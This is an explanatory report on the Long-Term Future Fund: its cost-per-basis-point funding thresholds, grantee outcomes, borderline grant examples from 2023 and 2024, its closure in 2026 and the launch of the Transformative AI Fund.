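The strictest price assumes that the whole field spends all its money and removes all the risk. If it had $10 billion and the risk was 20%, or 2,000 basis points, each basis point would cost $5M. Sempere used ranges instead of single figures and got an average of about $5.4M. He thought funders should be eager to support anything cheaper. His upper limit, about $3 billion, assumes a worldwide effort by tens of millions of people over many years, and he would reject anything that cost more. The estimate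 for technical AI safety research ranged from $1.8M to $1.25 billion, and SoGive questioned several of the inputs.

At these prices, the LTFF's average grant of $34,600 would have to reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by about 1 in 1.6 million to pass the strict test, or 1 in 870 million to pass the lenient one. Nobody could check whether four months' support for a physics student had done either. The fund's own bar didn't require such estimates, because it only ranked applications against each other, but it gave donors no way to compare the LTFF with anyone else. Sempere's method allows that comparison if donors are willing to rely on very uncertain guesses. Zhang had once made such a guess, $100M to $1 billion per basis point, based on his gut feeling about the available grants.

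Sempere had decided against using the LTFF as his benchmark because its marginal grants got worse fairly quickly as it spent more, so the standard would keep moving. Its value might also vary enormously from year to year. He thought the fund spent only about an hour on each grant, which seems too low, since Habryka's figure of one and a half full-time staff works out at roughly three hours for every application, including the rejected ones. Sempere was also less convinced than the fund's managers of the importance of technical AI research, and he thought, based on unpublished work, that the fund's track record was not great.

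### What happened to the grantees

The one published review of that record, Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), covers a much earlier period. Sempere searched online for the results of 23 grants worth about $804,000.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 10% |
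| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing but possibly about right for a fund that takes risks. The rate in his table is a little higher, with 11 of the 23 grants (48%) meeting or exceeding expectations. It would be 74% if the six grants with little information had all done so too. Some of those six may well have succeeded, because when Sempere followed up, he found that certain grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. One clear success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000.

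People who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do performed significantly better. This is discouraging for training grants, which go to people without much experience, although Sempere did not report results for those grants separately.

The fund's own evidence is thin. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, from December 2024, lists helping talented people move into existential risk work as one of the fund's main functions, but its case rests on the shortage of other funders who do this. Bergal, in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, likewise judged the fund's overall impact positive largely because it reached people and projects that others missed. Managers had promised evaluations in 2023, but during the video-game dispute one manager said that the fund had commissioned some retrospective work, was unhappy with the results and was looking for a better approach.

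*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests comparing people just above a programme's cut-off with people just below it, a method that would have suited the LTFF well. The fund had hundreds of scored applications and could have checked whether trainees it narrowly accepted were more likely to be working in AI safety a few years later than those it narrowly rejected. It seems never to have published such a comparison.

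## The bar after August 2023, up to the fund's closure

### What the appeal raised

The August appeal raised money quickly at first. By September 13, 2023, two weeks after it appeared, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1M, which Open Philanthropy's match increased to $3.3M. Linch and calebp added a note saying the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could still make good grants with more.

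The $3.3M would let the fund spend about $550,000 a month, a little over half of the $1M it was aiming for. Zhang calculated that this would pay for every project in August's $1M tier and about half of those in the $5M tier. The bar of 2.9 was probably already near that point, so the money could keep the bar roughly where it was but not lower it back to 2.5.

One reader wrote that they would have donated $300,000 to $400,000 that day, worth up to $1.2M with the match, if they had not suspected that AI safety was a front for making AI more capable. Several fund managers replied, and Zhang summarised their answer in *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), a report on the fund's next eleven months of grants. They could give no strong assurance that the fund's work was good on balance, because it is very hard to be sure of doing good in such a speculative field. Zhang guessed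 that the managers who replied were more negative than the typical fund manager.

Giving then slowed. By November donors had given about $1.28M of the $1.75M that Open Philanthropy would match, only about $180,000 more than in mid-September. They eventually gave the full $1.75M, so the appeal raised at least $5.25M, against a target of $6.2M.

### Fewer grants, then a lower bar

From May 2023 to March 2024, the fund's managers recommended grants worth $6.29M and paid out $5.36M of that amount, in 141 grants. The table compares those months with the previous sixteen, which Bergal and colleagues covered.

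| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Acceptance rate | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Acceptance rate without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

The fund saved money by making fewer grants, not smaller ones. An applicant's chance of success fell by almost half, and the higher bar could explain much of that. Raising the bar from 2.0 to 2.9 excluded perhaps 57% of grants, based on the fund's estimates for the two increases combined. But the earlier and later periods both included some months at about 2.5, so their average bars differed by less than 0.9. Applications may also have become weaker, or managers may have scored them more strictly.

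The bar rose several times in 2023 and peaked around September. Donations then let the fund lower it, and by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their report it was back to about 2.5, its level in early 2023. Zhang expected it to stay fairly steady for some months, but thought that in the longer run it would vary more than it had before 2023 and depend more on what individual donors gave.

The fund had become stricter about interpretability research, which it had supported early. For two years the LTFF had paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months, and his team had found a way to identify interpretable features inside language models. Anthropic published similar work, and independent researchers who had received LTFF money may have gone on to jobs there. With more funding and jobs available elsewhere, the managers set a moderately higher bar for new interpretability grants, partly to encourage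 work on other approaches.

In the same period, the fund made a disputed grant despite its high bar. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for people entering AI safety, received $99,330. The manager who investigated the application strongly supported it, but two others who studied it in detail doubted that it met the bar. They worried that the group had too many projects and that newcomers might judge the whole field by mediocre websites. The managers voted to approve the grant. Zhang explained that the fund generally leaned towards funding an application when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because it thought individual enthusiasm was better than consensus at finding occasional big successes. The scoring system allows for this within limits, since at a bar of 2.9, one score of 5 is enough if two other managers' scores average more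 than 1.85.

### Ten narrow rejections in November 2023

In August, Zhang and Parikh did not know how much money would arrive, so an extra donation might have paid for projects in any of several tiers. By November they had a better idea of what the fund could spend each month and who was applying, so Parikh could publish a much narrower list of ten fictional grants, representing those the fund had rejected by a small margin. He based each on one to three real applications from roughly the previous three months.

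A software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies asked for $50,000 to spend six months retraining for a technical job in AI safety. A graduate with less than three years' experience wanted $40,000 to spend six months in Washington, D.C., meeting more than 50 people who worked on AI governance and applying for jobs. A doctoral student asked for $100,000 to finish a PhD over sixteen months. The student had moved away from the original topic to study how AI systems can learn the wrong goals from incomplete information.

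The largest of the ten was $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research by someone who had written several well-received posts and lived in an expensive area. The only one unrelated to AI was $25,000 for a former academic to study how Australia could cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. This applicant had published in prestigious journals and already had useful contacts.

The bar was still above 2.5 that November, so most of these applications probably scored between 2.5 and 2.9 and would have belonged in August's $5M tier. They do not sound like obvious failures. Another rejected applicant, who wanted $50,000 to build lie detectors for language models, had already done fairly well with a smaller LTFF grant. According to the description, those results were not in the top 5% of what grantees had produced the year before, which suggests the fund could be demanding when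 grantees applied again.

Grants just above the bar looked much like those just below it, because quality did not drop sharply there, though it had at times in the past. The list of ten was therefore also a fair guide to the weakest grants the fund was still making. It became a better guide within months, when the bar came down and Zhang and colleagues told donors to think of the ten as grants that the fund would now narrowly accept. The same application from someone like the software engineer could have been rejected in the autumn and funded in the spring.

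A reader asked whether the fund ever offered applicants less than they requested, since if someone accepted 80% of the amount, each dollar would do 25% more good, which might clear the bar. The managers did this fairly regularly, but applicants often had other options that made a 20% cut unattractive. Some applicants had already asked for low pay. The software engineer, for example, requested half of his previous salary, while the fund often offered about 70% of industry pay.

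Parikh was not certain that small grants were the best use of donors' money. He was seriously considering spending part of the next four months finding out what larger, more established organisations would do with extra funding. If their marginal projects were better, the LTFF might start funding them. He also expected such grants to take much less work per dollar to evaluate.

### Nine borderline grants in November 2024

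A year later the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more fictional grants, this time a mix of narrow acceptances and narrow rejections from the previous six months. The smallest was $6,000 for someone with a full-time job in industry to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with short programs that people can read. An expert in international law would get $25,000 to finish a book on governing catastrophic risks from AI. A group in Southeast Asia would get $50,000 for a year of events and teaching meant to bring more people into AI safety.

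The larger requests included $60,000 for six months of research on deception in language models and $105,000 for ten months of work on standards for screening DNA orders, to keep companies from unknowingly making dangerous sequences. The largest was $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting the behaviour of AI systems.

One reader enjoyed the post but wanted to know which of the nine examples had passed the bar. The reader was not sure that any had, because the closing paragraph described them as "at or just below" the threshold. Not knowing the result for any one grant may not matter much to a donor, since projects on either side of the bar were supposed to be similar. All nine results together would have been more informative, and might have shown, for instance, whether the fund was turning down long PhDs and accepting short projects, or the reverse.

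### From beginners to people with training

Three of the ten grants in the 2023 list would have helped someone move into a new job: the software engineer, the graduate in Washington, and a think-tank fellow who needed $10,000, mostly for an immigration lawyer, to qualify for work in the US government. None of the nine grants in the 2024 list has that purpose. Several would instead pay people with a track record in research or policy to continue their work.

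This fits what Zhang wrote in December 2024. Over the previous year or two, the fund had made fewer career-transition grants to people just starting out, and he expected the trend to continue. It was giving more to successful mid-career people who wanted to change fields, and to people who already had some training and could do useful work straight away. His main example of the second group was participants in MATS (formerly SERI MATS). Usually more than two-thirds of each cohort applied to the LTFF, and many of their applications were competitive.

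Zhang was mostly pleased about the reason for the change: beginners had more options for training and work. BlueDot Impact offered introductory courses on AI safety and pandemics, MATS supplied mentors, and companies, universities and governments had become more willing to hire junior researchers. He also thought a structured programme was probably better for a trainee than a stipend, because life as a grantee could be quite poor.

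Managers had also come to use MATS as a standard for judging other training. When Gabriel Mukobi asked for help with tuition for a master's degree at Stanford, some managers were sceptical of his research ideas and unsure how useful master's degrees were. According to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, the managers compared him with MATS graduates who were only just worth funding, decided that he was better at setting his own direction, and gave him $40,680. Four of the six PhD programmes he applied to accepted him, and he finished early, so he didn't need the whole grant. A beginner without a mentor, a degree place or a research record would have done badly in that comparison.

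The two lists are weak evidence of the shift by themselves. Randomly splitting the nineteen descriptions into lists of ten and nine would put all three job moves in the list of ten about one time in eight. Even that calculation assumes the examples were chosen at random, but Parikh chose the November 2023 ones to show some of the most promising projects the fund had turned down.

The other differences are no stronger evidence of a change. The average request rose from $46,700 in 2023 to $62,900 in 2024, but without the three-year PhD the 2024 average would be $48,900. Nine of the ten grants in the first list concern AI, compared with seven of the nine in the second. The other two in the second list are about biosecurity, which is weak evidence that the fund was becoming more interested in it. The fund also wrote far more about applicants' achievements in the 2024 descriptions than in those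 from August 2023, which may explain some of the apparent rise in experience.

The fund also did not attach a score to the 2024 list. The fund's bar may have been higher or lower than a year before, and a donor could not tell how much of the difference between the two years' lists came from the bar and how much from the applicants.

### The closure

In December 2024 Zhang still argued that the LTFF should continue until other organisations could do its work. He recalled that when he joined in January 2022 there was serious talk of shutting it down, and noted that many of the proposed replacements had never appeared. By August 2026 Parikh thought that enough replacements had appeared. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he wrote that other funders had set up programmes making large numbers of grants for technical safety research, career changes, policy and field-building.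 Employees of AI companies were also expected to give away billions of dollars.

His second reason was that he and the other managers had better uses for their time. The LTFF had always relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research, because Parikh thought full-time grantmakers struggled to develop deep knowledge of a field. But small grants take a lot of work, and he admitted that making them benefits from dedicated staff. Some managers planned to keep making grants part-time elsewhere. Habryka had started a funding platform, Lightcone Commons, which Parikh hoped would help many ambitious projects start.

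The third reason was legal and administrative. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which housed EA Funds by then, had to manage the risks of unusual grants, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to political advocacy. These were often the grants that excited Parikh most, but they took disproportionate time, and he noticed that he was considering only grants that CEA could easily handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work that way.

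EA Funds reported that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35M in total. Based on figures in the fund's reports, it granted about half of that money in the 27 months from January 2022 to March 2024.

### The last $3.7 million

The fund had about $3.7M left. Its managers set aside about $2.8M for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and gave about $0.9M to a new fund for AI safety. At the fund's rate of spending in 2023 and early 2024, $2.8M would have lasted nearly six months. Spending it quickly on the LTFF's own applicants might have required a much lower bar, and Parikh saw avoiding a significant drop in the bar as an advantage of the plan.

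Lightcone Commons helped by giving the managers more projects to choose from. With applicants' agreement, they shared almost all LTFF applications with the platform, and they planned to distribute most of the $2.8M through its first round. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them, whereas the LTFF used a single average score. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one were giving $2M and the other $6M, they would pay $20,000 and $60,000 towards an $80,000 project. The LTFF could therefore fund projects further down its managers' list when a larger donor favoured the same ones.

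Lightcone Commons normally charges funders 5% but waived the fee for the LTFF, to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest with Habryka, who belonged to both. A reader welcomed the waiver but thought the more important conflict of interest was in choosing who got grants. The field was so small, the reader argued, that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader considered this inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

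Parikh expected the first round to distribute between $15M and $25M. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thezvi, one of the round's evaluators, put the likely total at about $20M, so the LTFF would have been a fairly small participant. Lightcone Commons' page, *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy*, now says that the round's grants are decided. The LTFF does not appear to have published its own account of its final grants.

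### The Transformative AI Fund

The new Transformative AI Fund opened on the day the LTFF's closure became public. Parikh advises it, but he did not want it to inherit the LTFF's name, because he thought the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Lowe Lundin, who heads the new fund, works on it full-time and planned to hire another grantmaker. EA Funds hopes full-time staff will answer faster and more reliably, which the LTFF's part-time managers had struggled to do. It is less certain that they will judge projects as well as the part-time managers did, given Parikh's doubts about full-time grantmaking.

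The fund mainly supports technical AI safety and AI governance, along with forecasting and efforts to bring people into these fields. It expects to make a few grants on other questions, such as digital sentience, but does not support biosecurity or nuclear projects unless they also involve AI. The study of Australia after a nuclear war would no longer qualify, and the work on DNA screening probably would not either. Grants are typically below $150,000 and should rarely exceed $300,000.

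EA Funds argues that organisations are now scarcer than money. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended charitable spending. This money is useful only if there are organisations that can hire people and run projects, and those take time to build. There are already many courses, fellowships and training grants for individuals, but much less help for someone starting an organisation. A founder may face months of uncertain fundraising instead of a safe job, and a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a trial project happens.

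This is nearly the opposite of the LTFF's position in 2023, when it had good applicants and no money for them. The new fund still needs donations. It started with about $1M and thought it could usefully spend several times as much, and the expected billions may arrive late or go to other causes. The fund also still plans to support training. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists courses of that kind for researchers and practitioners among the work the fund supports.

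EA Funds promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked donors to judge the new fund by its reports, not by the launch announcement. It had apparently not published a report by early December.
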